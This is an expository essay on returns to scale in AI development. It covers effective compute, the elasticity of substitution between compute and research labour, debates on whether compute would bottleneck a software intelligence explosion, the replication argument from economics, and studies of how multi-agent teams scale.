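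Trends over time alone cannot measure returns to scale, because methods improve while inputs grow. Ord cites Epoch AI's older estimates that training compute was growing fourfold a year and that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. Together, these multiply *effective compute*, which counts both, by 12 a year. At that pace, effective compute would grow 91-fold in less than two years, compared with more than three years from extra compute alone.

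The same estimates change what METR's trend implies. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. If all of that growth came from a fourfold increase in compute, the time horizon would grow as roughly the 1.7th power of compute, which means increasing returns. If it came from a twelvefold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as extra compute, the power would be about 0.93, which means slightly decreasing returns. The comparison is rough because the growth rates come from different years.

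Ord objects that algorithmic progress of this kind reduces the compute needed for every result by a constant factor but does not change how steep the curve is. Lu accepts the curve and concludes that, because each further reduction in loss requires disproportionately more compute, continued progress depends on repeatedly doubling the compute that a given supply of energy, hardware and time can provide.

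Methods may now be improving faster than those estimates assumed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who attributes a very large part of the acceleration in AI research to gains in compute efficiency rather than to more compute.

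Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, separates progress that comes with changes in perplexity from progress at a fixed perplexity, a split that roughly but not exactly matches scale and method. The study covered 19 reasoning models with published parameters, released from January 2025 to July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each model's perplexity before its later training and fitted an equation that predicted its Epoch Capabilities Index score from that perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models with published parameters improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 percent of the pace remained when perplexity did not change (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent).

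Perplexity improves with both larger budgets and better methods. Gains at fixed perplexity also come from both, since developers have been spending more compute on reinforcement learning while getting better at it. Ivanov's result shows that a curve of loss against compute leaves out about half of the recent progress in these models, but it does not show how much of either half came from scale.

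## How far one input can replace another

A developer that lacks text can use more compute instead, by repeating the text it has or averaging several models. How easily one input can replace another determines whether a scarce input slows growth or caps it. Economists measure this ease by the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma).

σ describes how a producer that minimises its costs responds to prices. When compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, the producer uses about σ percent more compute per worker. At σ = 2 it shifts strongly towards the cheaper input. At σ = 0 it keeps the same mix whatever the prices, because the inputs work only in fixed proportions, much as planes and pilots do.

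### The CES function

The usual formula is the *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) function, in which σ has the same value at every mix of inputs:

output = [a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·X^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

C is compute, X is all other inputs combined, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), which credits the function to Arrow and colleagues, treats such a weight as a share of the tasks in production rather than a share of income. If both inputs start at 1, the weight is also compute's initial share of spending in a balanced bundle.

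The exponent ρ is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1. As σ approaches 1, the function approaches the Cobb–Douglas form. The table shows output when compute has a weight of 0.3, with all inputs and output starting at 1.

| Change in inputs | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute × 2 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| Compute × 10 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.72 |
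| Compute × 1,024 | 1.43 | 8 | 106 |
| Unlimited compute | 1.43 | No limit | No limit |
| All inputs × 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

With σ = 0.5, output is 1/(0.3/C + 0.7). More compute shrinks 0.3/C towards zero, so output can never exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43. With σ = 1, output is C^0.3, as in the earlier Cobb–Douglas example. With σ = 2, output is (0.3·√C + 0.7)². Compute still has diminishing returns, but its marginal product falls from 0.3 towards 0.09 and never below it.

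The bottom row is the same in all three columns because the CES function, in this form, has constant returns to scale at any σ. The value of σ therefore matters only to an agent that can't multiply every input and has to substitute some inputs for others.

The values in the top row are also nearly the same. Someone who only saw compute double would need to measure output very accurately to tell σ = 0.5 from σ = 2, but the two technologies' outputs differ by a factor of 74 when compute grows 1,024-fold.

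For any σ below 1, the ceiling is the weight on the fixed inputs raised to the power −σ/(1 − σ). If the fixed inputs had a weight of 0.07 instead of 0.7, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be 14.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a similar change, in which research tasks are complements (σ below 1) and better AI reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The ceiling can then keep rising even if tasks never become easier to substitute for one another.

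The scaling law for language models also has an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is about 0.74 between parameters and new text with the corrected constants. This is why enlarging a model on a fixed amount of text can reduce loss only to a certain level. Unlike the returns to compute, σ does not change with the scale used to measure a model's quality, because it depends only on which combinations of parameters and text give equally good models.

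### Capital, labour and energy

Economists have studied σ most for capital (machines and buildings) and labour. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, built up an estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing from individual plants. When wages rise, each plant can use more machinery per worker, and production can also move from plants that rely on labour to plants that rely on machines. Raval (2018), in *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology*, estimated σ within plants at 0.3 to 0.5. Substitution is easier for an industry than for a single plant, so an estimate made at one level may not hold at another.

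Other estimates vary a good deal. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found a mean of 0.9. After they corrected for publication bias and two problems of method, the mean fell to 0.3.

How easily capital replaces labour also depends on the kind of capital. Using data on Korean firms, Aum and Shin found σ of 0.6 between equipment and labour but 1.6 between software and labour. Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, found a similar division in Europe, where information technology and intellectual property together replaced labour fairly easily, while traditional capital complemented it. An AI company's data centre is equipment that runs software, so these results do not show which figure would apply to it.

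Energy is harder to replace, at least in the short run. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, concluded from US data that the short-run σ between energy and a combination of capital and labour is very low. In a working-paper version, Hassler and colleagues called it "near Leontief", meaning that the inputs are used in almost fixed proportions. A factory owner whose furnaces are designed for a certain amount of fuel can do little to use less when its price suddenly rises.

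Given more time, people can design furnaces that use less energy. *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2012) found that energy-saving technology responded strongly to the oil-price shocks of the 1970s. Their 2021 paper infers significant substitutability in the long run. The long-run figure includes the effects of invention, whereas the short-run figure mostly reflects what producers can do with the machines they already have.

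Chips and electric power are needed in nearly fixed proportions. A chip designed to draw 700 watts does nothing without power, and supplying 1,400 watts does not double its speed. An operator with only enough power for 100,000 such chips gains little by installing another 10,000. Extra chips can replace some power, because running more chips at a lower speed uses less energy per calculation, but the saving is limited. A new generation of chips that does twice as many calculations per unit of energy has a much larger effect, because it doubles the compute that the same power supply can support.

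σ may also rise with time because people reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, takes this idea from the economist Charles Jones. New workers in a factory with no new machines at first get in each other's way, and later the factory finds methods that make better use of them. In Jones's model, σ is 1 in the long run. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could complete a similar reorganisation of research in days or weeks.

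How far one input can replace another in the long run is uncertain. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses long-run estimates of the elasticity of substitution for the whole economy of 0.45 to 0.87, still below 1. New research methods also need testing, and if the tests use compute, a shortage of compute limits how fast research can be reorganised.

### Would compute hold back AI research?

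AI companies combine researchers' thinking with compute for experiments, and AI models now do part of the thinking. If models did all of it, better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who could then find still better algorithms. Davidson calls this kind of acceleration, with no additional hardware, a *software intelligence explosion*. Whether a fixed supply of compute would stop it depends heavily on σ between cognitive labour and experimental compute.

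Researchers at Epoch AI argued that it probably would. They took a σ of about 0.7 for US manufacturing from Oberfield and Raval (2014), an earlier version of the 2021 paper, and said that even this value would end the acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson tried to reconstruct the argument with a CES function, in which a σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With equal weights on labour and compute, an unlimited number of perfect researchers would then speed up algorithmic progress only about sixfold.

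Equal weights are a convenient assumption. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute makes up 59 to 75 percent of research spending at leading AI companies, or about two thirds. If companies minimise their costs, two thirds is a better weight for compute, and it lowers every ceiling. The third column of the table follows *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the forum version of Davidson's note, and the last column applies the same formula with the higher weight.

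| ρ | σ | Maximum speed-up, compute weight 1/2 | Maximum speed-up, compute weight 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | No limit | No limit |

Small differences in σ produce large differences in the ceiling, especially when σ is near 1. Oberfield and Raval found a range of 0.5 to 0.7, which with equal weights would rule out a ceiling much above 6, but their range is for manufacturing. The few estimates for AI research itself vary too widely to distinguish a maximum speed-up of 6 from one of 1,000.

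Davidson thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and doubts for several reasons that manufacturing is a good guide. One is that studies of manufacturing typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. *Comment on Barnett 2025* similarly argues that we can't tell from an elasticity measured now whether the whole economy will hit a bottleneck later.

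The manufacturing studies also measure the effect of more workers, whereas AIs doing research could become smarter and faster as well. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best employee instead of the median, and their median answer was six times. If that is right, improving staff within the human range would be enough to produce the entire speed-up that σ = 0.7 allows. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they illustrate why Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible.

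Davidson also argues that abundant researchers could use less compute by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and thinking harder about which to run. A washing-machine factory has few comparable options. AI might also improve by several routes, and it would be enough for one of them to avoid the compute bottleneck. These points suggest a higher σ but don't determine its value, and Davidson's range depends largely on judgement about how much such savings could achieve.

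Even ρ = −0.2 noticeably reduces the gains from extra labour well below the ceiling. With equal weights, ten times the labour makes research 2.8 times as fast, compared with 3.2 times under Cobb–Douglas. A thousand times the labour makes it about 10 times as fast, compared with 32 times. Davidson concluded that compute was unlikely to block the early stages of an explosion but could well matter after a few powers of ten. He put the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10 to 40 percent.

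### The growth of compute since 2012

A commenter on the forum version objected to any low σ on historical grounds. In the 13 years since AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight powers of ten, and the labour devoted to leading AI research by perhaps three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, researchers should have become the bottleneck long ago and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute, but they have continued to spend heavily on it.

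In a CES function with ρ = −0.4, a 10,000-fold rise in compute per researcher divides the ratio of compute spending to labour spending by 40. If compute accounts for two thirds of spending now, it would have accounted for nearly 99 percent in 2012. Doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would then have sped up progress by less than 1 percent, which is hard to believe.

Davidson accepted the objection for raw compute, but replied that the relevant input might be the number of *near-frontier experiments*, meaning experiments whose size is a set fraction, such as 1 percent, of the largest training run. Training runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so a company may be able to run no more of these experiments than it could ten years ago. In that case, researchers have become more plentiful relative to experiments, though by a much smaller factor. If effective research labour grew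 tenfold while the number of experiments stayed the same, ρ = −0.4 would reduce labour's share of spending from 50 to about 28 percent, so extra researchers would still be useful.

Counting experiments this way makes a low σ compatible with the past only if large experiments are essential. Davidson doubts that they are, because researchers might learn enough from tests that use ever smaller fractions of a company's compute. He also thinks the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen considerably over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than total compute. Algorithmic progress did not slow as a result.

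Other evidence suggests that research effort may not easily replace compute. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few innovations that help more at larger scales. Researchers working only with small models could miss the value of these innovations, and with a fixed supply of training compute they could not use those that help only in larger runs.

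### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at AI companies directly. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. In their model, the speed at which algorithms improve is

θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

A is the current quality of algorithms, K is compute for research, L is cognitive labour, and F is a CES function. θ is a constant, φ describes how existing progress affects the next improvement, and λ is the parallelization penalty, which reduces the benefit of many researchers working at once. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI becomes a perfect replacement for human researchers and that the quantity of hardware is fixed.

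If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, the fixed compute caps F, and growth becomes explosive only if φ itself is greater than 1. A constant number of human researchers would then already be enough to cause an explosion, which they consider implausible. If σ equals 1, the benefit of extra labour depends on labour's weight, so a large compute share makes an explosion harder.

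They estimated σ from prices. A company that minimises its costs chooses compute and staff so that

ln(K/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/r)

where H is the number of human staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. σ is the slope of the line relating the logarithm of compute per employee to the logarithm of the wage relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu allowed each company its own constant, to account for lasting differences between companies.

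As compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, companies increased compute per employee more than proportionally, which suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes. The estimated elasticity of substitution was σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. At that value, a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute corresponds to a 380-fold rise in compute per employee.

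The second version replaces K with the number of *frontier experiments*, which is K divided by the compute used for training, multiplied by a constant that allows for learning from smaller experiments. This changes the price trend. If compute becomes 10 times cheaper while training runs become 100 times larger, an experiment of the same relative size costs 10 times more. Companies that keep paying for such experiments instead of using more staff appear to find them hard to replace. Better algorithms don't ease the shortage of frontier experiments, because they make compute more productive by the same factor in experiments and in the main training run.

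The estimate from this version was σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after including uncertainty in the data. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, the inputs would have to be used in fixed proportions, so more researchers would add nothing without more frontier experiments.

Adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate of σ a great deal, which should not have happened if the version with raw compute were correct. This is evidence for the version with frontier experiments, but it is weak evidence, because if both versions are wrong, the extra variable can make the error larger.

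The data have serious gaps. The headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff. Reliable wage figures come from the financial statements of DeepMind and, for its early years, OpenAI, and most of the rest are inferred from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company used each year.

The weakest figure is research compute. A news report put OpenAI's spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute in 2024, and the paper applies that ratio to every company and year. This is especially damaging for the second version, because if research compute is always a third of training compute, every company runs the same number of frontier experiments every year. All the variation in experiments per employee then comes from the number of employees, so the data cannot show whether companies ran more or fewer experiments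 as prices changed.

Later evidence suggests a very different ratio. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs took 9.6 percent of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 percent at the Chinese company MiniMax, and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, also Chinese. Spending on experiments and other development work was therefore between three and nine times spending on final runs. The estimates of σ would be biased if the ratio changed over the decade, but not by a constant error in the ratio, because the constant term absorbs it.

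Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways and described the results as qualitatively similar.

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

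The second column is consistently close to zero or below it. The first is less stable than their description implies. Calculating the price of compute differently moves the estimate from above the critical value of 1 to 0.89, and the estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67. Even without the dispute about frontier experiments, the data do not firmly establish that compute and labour are substitutes.

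*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include both Whitfill and Wu, describes the 2025 findings as inconclusive. New data of the same kind would be harder to interpret, because the original analysis assumed that AI did none of the research. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That compute should now be counted partly as labour.

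Experiments could avoid many of these problems. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and checking whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both labour and compute across teams, perhaps using AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost.

The easiest proposed method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. The last answer would measure returns to scale for those two inputs. The first two would be less useful for estimating σ. With equal weights, doubling one input multiplies output by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2, a difference too small to detect from managers' guesses. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the two cases much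 better, because output would be multiplied by 1.8 in the first case and 4.3 in the second, but few managers have experienced a change that large.

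## Copying a whole operation

An operator who can get more of every input can build the same operation again, which is simpler than substituting one input for another. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of a firm that wants to double its output of computers and can build an equivalent factory across the street, with equivalent workers and materials. Economists call this the *replication argument*, and it is the main reason for expecting constant returns to scale.

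### The argument and its premises

Romer (1990), in *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, states the argument using two kinds of input. A *rival* input, such as a chip or a worker, can serve only one use at a time, while a *nonrival* input, such as a chemical formula or a chip design, can serve any number at once. Let R stand for the rival inputs, N for the nonrival ones and F(R, N) for output.

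The argument starts from the assumption that anyone who recreates the relevant conditions of a process will get the same result again. Romer calls this "both a statement of faith and a definition of relevant initial conditions". A second process needs its own complete set of rival inputs. It can use the same designs and formulas as the first, because using a design in one place takes nothing away from its use in another. Two sets of R with one N therefore produce twice the output, and in general

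F(λR, N) = λF(R, N) for λ = 1, 2, 3, …

If N improves as well, output rises by more than the factor λ, which is one source of increasing returns.

Copying an operation sets a minimum for the output from doubled inputs, because the operator may find a better use for them than running two copies. Lipsey (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Non-Linear Scale Effects*, distinguishes replication from reconfiguration. An airline can replicate by buying more of the 150-seat aircraft it already flies, or reconfigure by switching to 300-seat aircraft, which typically cost less per passenger-kilometre.

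The formula also holds only for whole numbers of copies. If a firm with one plant wants 50 percent more output, it must either overwork that plant or run two plants at three quarters of their best rate, and both raise the cost per unit. The problem shrinks as the number of plants grows. A firm with 100 plants can produce half a plant's worth of extra output by running each plant 0.5 percent faster.

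Copying also keeps the mix of inputs the same. Opening a second fast-food outlet identical to the first doesn't show that an outlet could run with almost no staff or almost no equipment. Similarly, the replication argument doesn't apply to an AI operator that can double its chips but not its power supply.

The conclusion rests on the premises that the list of inputs is complete, the copies do not interfere with one another, and the operator can duplicate every rival input.

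In many supposed cases of decreasing returns, at least one input has not been doubled. Economists used to explain decreasing returns by the difficulty of managing a large firm. HET Website's *Returns to Scale* objects that this explanation doubles everything except the manager, so it describes diminishing returns to the other inputs. The same problem arises with doubling the fishing boats on the North Sea, or, in Vilfredo Pareto's example, the railway lines out of Paris. Each boat catches fewer fish and each train carries fewer passengers because the North Sea and Paris have not been doubled.

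The missing input can account for much of a firm's profit. *Firm and Market Supply*, a set of lecture notes, cites a 2019 study by Smith and colleagues of firms whose profits are taxed as their owners' personal income. When an owner died, the firm's profits fell by more than 75 percent, which the researchers attribute to the loss of the owner's skills and knowledge. A rival who hired equivalent staff and bought equivalent equipment would have copied only a small part of what made such a firm profitable.

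Perfect copies can still interfere with each other. Suppose output means goods delivered to customers. If a second factory adds traffic to the roads and so raises delivery costs, doubling the factories will less than double output. One could equally call the road an input that nobody doubled, so the premise that copies don't interfere overlaps with the premise that the list of inputs is complete.

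Whether an operator can duplicate the inputs depends on the industry. A maker of razor blades can build another plant in an empty field. Mines, forests and city shops are harder to copy because no two sites are quite alike. Lipsey also describes the draining of early coal mines, where horses walked in circles to drive the pumps. Horses were plentiful, but only so many could fit around one pithead, and the cost per unit of power rose well before the space ran out. Lipsey concludes that only evidence about the particular case can settle whether copying is possible.

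### The hidden fixed factor

Lipsey quotes a much stronger conclusion from John Eatwell, who wrote in an economics encyclopaedia that, leaving aside inputs that come only in lumps, "there can be no such things as decreasing returns to scale". If doubling all the listed inputs fails to double output, defenders of this view infer that an input is missing from the list.

In 1959 the economist Lionel McKenzie showed that such a missing input can always be supplied on paper. Suppose f(z) gives output from the listed inputs z, with decreasing returns. Add an invented input t, which McKenzie called the *entrepreneurial factor*, and define a new function:

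F(z, t) = t · f(z/t)

When t is 1, F equals f, so the two functions describe the same firm. Doubling both z and t leaves z/t unchanged and doubles the t in front, so output doubles and F has constant returns to scale. The method works for any concave function f that gives no output without inputs. Such a function cannot have increasing returns.

In the version of the four-input example whose exponents sum to 0.8, multiplying every input by 1,024 multiplied output by only 256. McKenzie's method adds an invented fifth input with an exponent of 0.2. Multiplying that input by 1,024 as well raises output by another factor of 4, for a total increase of 1,024 times. The method also sets the price of the fifth input equal to the profit the firm made when only four inputs were counted. If each of the other inputs earns its marginal product, together they receive 80 percent of revenue, and the remaining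 20 percent counts as payment for the fifth.

Lipsey complains that this can turn the replication argument into a tautology. If "input" means anything whose absence would cause decreasing returns, no observation could count against constant returns. The complaint is fair when nobody can identify the missing input, but it has less force when someone can name the input and predict what more of it would do. For example, the claim that output per boat falls because the fish are limited is testable, since a second fleet of the same size, sent to another sea with as many fish, should catch as much as the first.

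An agent that can enlarge only the four listed inputs gets 256 times the output, whether an economist calls this decreasing returns to four inputs or constant returns to five. McKenzie's point is useful because it draws attention to the fifth input, and to whether the agent could identify it and get more of it.

### Fixed supply and Romer's "red herring"

Romer accepts that the world's limited supply of land or able managers makes it impossible to copy everything at once, but he calls this objection to the replication argument a "red herring".

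Romer wanted to show that an economy that uses valuable designs cannot consist entirely of firms that take market prices as given. With constant returns to the rival inputs, paying each of them its marginal product uses up all the revenue, and nothing is left to pay for the designs. This reasoning requires only that *one* activity could double its output by doubling its inputs. The extra land and managers could come from other firms, even when their total supply is fixed.

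Copying an operation with inputs bought from others doesn't necessarily increase total output. Suppose an agent owns 1 percent of the world's chips and the number of chips is fixed. It can double its holding six times by buying from others, reaching 64 percent, and its own output will double each time, as the replication argument implies. A seventh doubling would take 128 percent of the chips. The previous owners lose the output they produced with the chips they sold, so total output rises only if the agent uses those chips better than they did.

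A fixed total supply of chips therefore matters little to a small operation, apart from its effect on prices, but it matters a great deal to an operation that already uses much of that supply. The large operation could keep doubling only if someone made more chips.

### Returns to scale in real firms

If hidden factors and interference were serious problems for most businesses, measured returns to scale should fall well below constant. *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production* (Basu and Fernald, 1995) found that a typical broad industry in the United States had constant or slightly decreasing returns.

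*Scalable versus Productive Technologies* (2024) measures returns to scale in more detail, using the tax records of about 620,000 Canadian firms between 2001 and 2019. The data contain 4.3 million observations, each covering one firm in one year. The study adds up the percentage rises in output from 1 percent more labour, 1 percent more capital and 1 percent more intermediate inputs, which include materials and purchased services. A total of 1 means constant returns.

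| Position among firms in the same industry | Returns to scale | Output when all inputs double |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.92 | × 1.89 |
| Average | 0.96 | × 1.95 |
| 90th percentile | 1.00 | × 2.00 |
| 99th percentile | 1.08 | × 2.11 |

The average firm has nearly constant returns to scale, but even a small shortfall compounds as a firm grows. If returns stayed at 0.96 at every size, doubling all inputs ten times would multiply output by about 776, compared with 1,024 under constant returns. In McKenzie's terms, the average firm behaves as if it had a hidden fixed factor with an exponent of 0.04.

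Larger firms have higher returns to scale, with the largest 5 percent in each industry averaging 8 percentage points more than the smaller half. The study attributes 83 percent of this difference to lasting differences in technology rather than to growth itself. Firms whose methods were easier to scale up tended to become the large ones. The pattern also appears among manufacturing plants in the United States and firms in eleven European countries. In Britain, returns to scale seem to have risen over the long run, according to *Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity* (Kariel and Savagar, 2024).

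These figures mostly measure revenue, because tax records and accounts rarely list the quantities that a firm sold. *Using Firm Optimization to Evaluate and Estimate Returns to Scale* (2008) points out that estimates for individual firms therefore describe how revenue responds to inputs, so a firm that lowers its prices to sell more will appear to have lower returns than its technology provides. If selling 1 percent more required a price cut of just 0.04 percent, a firm with constant returns in physical output would show returns of 0.96 in revenue. The Canadian average is thus compatible with perfect replication. The comparison between large and small firms, which held up under several methods, is more secure than the average.

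### What copying an AI operation requires

An AI operation has an unusual mix of inputs because much of what makes it productive is in the model's *weights*, the file that stores its trained parameters. Romer compares nonrival inputs to the mechanical drawings for a turbine blade. The engineering for the first drawing might cost millions, but photocopies cost almost nothing. Weights fit this description well. A model with 10^12 parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in under three minutes.

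Running the second copy at the same scale requires a second set of everything else. If the original operation uses 100,000 chips that draw 700 watts each, the second copy needs another 100,000 chips and another 70 megawatts for the chips alone. It also needs its own cooling, buildings and network connections, and prices may have risen since the first set was bought.

Copies that serve separate customers come close to the ideal case. A model's answer to one customer's tax question does not depend on what another copy is doing for someone else, so a second data centre with the same chips and weights should handle as many requests as the first. Copies can still interfere with each other through things they share, such as a power line, a database or an outside website that limits how often they can visit. The second data centre also needs enough work to do, and it will add little output if the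 number of customers stays the same.

A human firm has to duplicate much more. Jones counts trained people among the rival inputs, and a firm that opens a second office must recruit and train new staff and find someone to manage them. Fast-food and hotel chains reduce this work by standardising their products and centralising purchasing and design, but every branch still needs its own trained staff. An AI developer pays to train the model once, and each copy starts with the original's skills. If the model also assigns the work and checks the results, copying the weights also duplicates the management. At least within each copy, that would remove the fixed factor that economists most often blamed for decreasing returns.

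Jobs that remain with people could become the new hidden factor. Suppose an operation's staff must approve every piece of work and can approve 1,000 pieces a day. With twice as many chips and copies but the same staff, the operation would still deliver 1,000 approved pieces a day.

Copying also achieves less when the product is nonrival. Two data centres that follow the same training recipe on the same text produce equivalent models. Averaging their predictions lowers the loss somewhat, as in the ensembling experiments, but for most purposes the second model is little more useful than a copy of the first. Romer describes two identical countries, cut off from each other, whose engineers make the same discoveries in the same order. If one country shared its designs, the other's engineers could stop work without lowering world output. To raise it, they would have to work on different problems,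 and their research would then no longer be an exact copy of the first country's.

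## Many copies working on one task

Copies of an AI can multiply output by serving separate customers. But the replication argument does not extend to a single shared task, such as writing one large program, because a second identical operation would only write the same program again. To write a better program or finish it sooner, the copies have to divide the work, share their progress and combine the results, none of which a lone worker has to do.

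The overhead of dividing a task among copies depends on how much the parts of the task affect one another. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) discusses teams of *agents*, which are language models that work through a task in steps, often with tools such as web search. One agent can water a garden while another goes shopping, and neither needs to know what the other is doing. Planning routes for many robots is harder to divide, because a good route for one robot may cause a collision with another. On one of the larger tasks in the paper, a team of six agents searched about twice as fast as a single agent.

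Communication can also grow much faster than the team. A team of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, so 10 agents form 45 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) credits Frederick Brooks with arguing in 1975 that communication effort in a software team rises with the square of its size. If everyone messages everyone else, the time each member spends on messages grows in proportion to the team's size. Sending all messages through a coordinator reduces the links to one per worker, but the coordinator then has to read everything.

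### Team size and communication

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) measured how token use changes with team size in web development. Teams of 1 to 32 agents, all running the model kimi-k2-turbo-preview, built applications such as an online shop and a library system. The number of tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members, then rose. The paper treats eight as the most efficient size, but total tokens kept rising with team size, so a single agent used the fewest. This experiment also did not measure whether larger teams built better applications, so the turning point shows only that total token use grew faster than team size beyond about eight agents.

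In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how answer quality changes with the number of agents. One to eight agents discussed exam questions for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent then gave the answer. Doubling the team from four to eight raises the total number of times agents read an earlier message from 66 to 276. The smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse as agents were added. The larger ones, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, often improved up to a small team size and then declined.

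Long transcripts can confuse a model, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with every conversation padded to the same length. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B answered 61 percent correctly with two agents, 73 percent with four and 65 percent with eight. The decline from four agents to eight is less certain than it looks, because each subject had only 17 questions, asked three times, and the scores were 37 and 33 correct out of 51. Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar rise and fall in a debate format, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but both models are from 2024 and the teams were small.

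### Dividing a fixed budget

The largest controlled comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using three models each from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5). Some teams had a coordinator, some had members who debated one another, some had both, and in others the members worked alone until a final step combined their answers. The table shows how the best and worst structures compared with a single agent, averaged over models.

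| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The results range from a gain of 80.8 percent to a loss of 70.0 percent, with an average of −0.3 percent. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read regulatory news while another reads company filings. Making an object in Minecraft, however, takes a few steps in a fixed order. In one example, a team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the object, although a single agent could do all this in three steps.

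Every team had the same total budget as the single agent, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. The experiment therefore measures the effect of splitting a fixed token budget, and a loss of 70 percent doesn't show that extra copies with their own compute would do harm. The loss does suggest that some tasks need one continuous line of reasoning, and that messages between agents can use up much of a small budget. The number of reasoning steps grew roughly as the 1.7th power of team size, which would mean about 157 steps for ten agents, compared with 7 for one.

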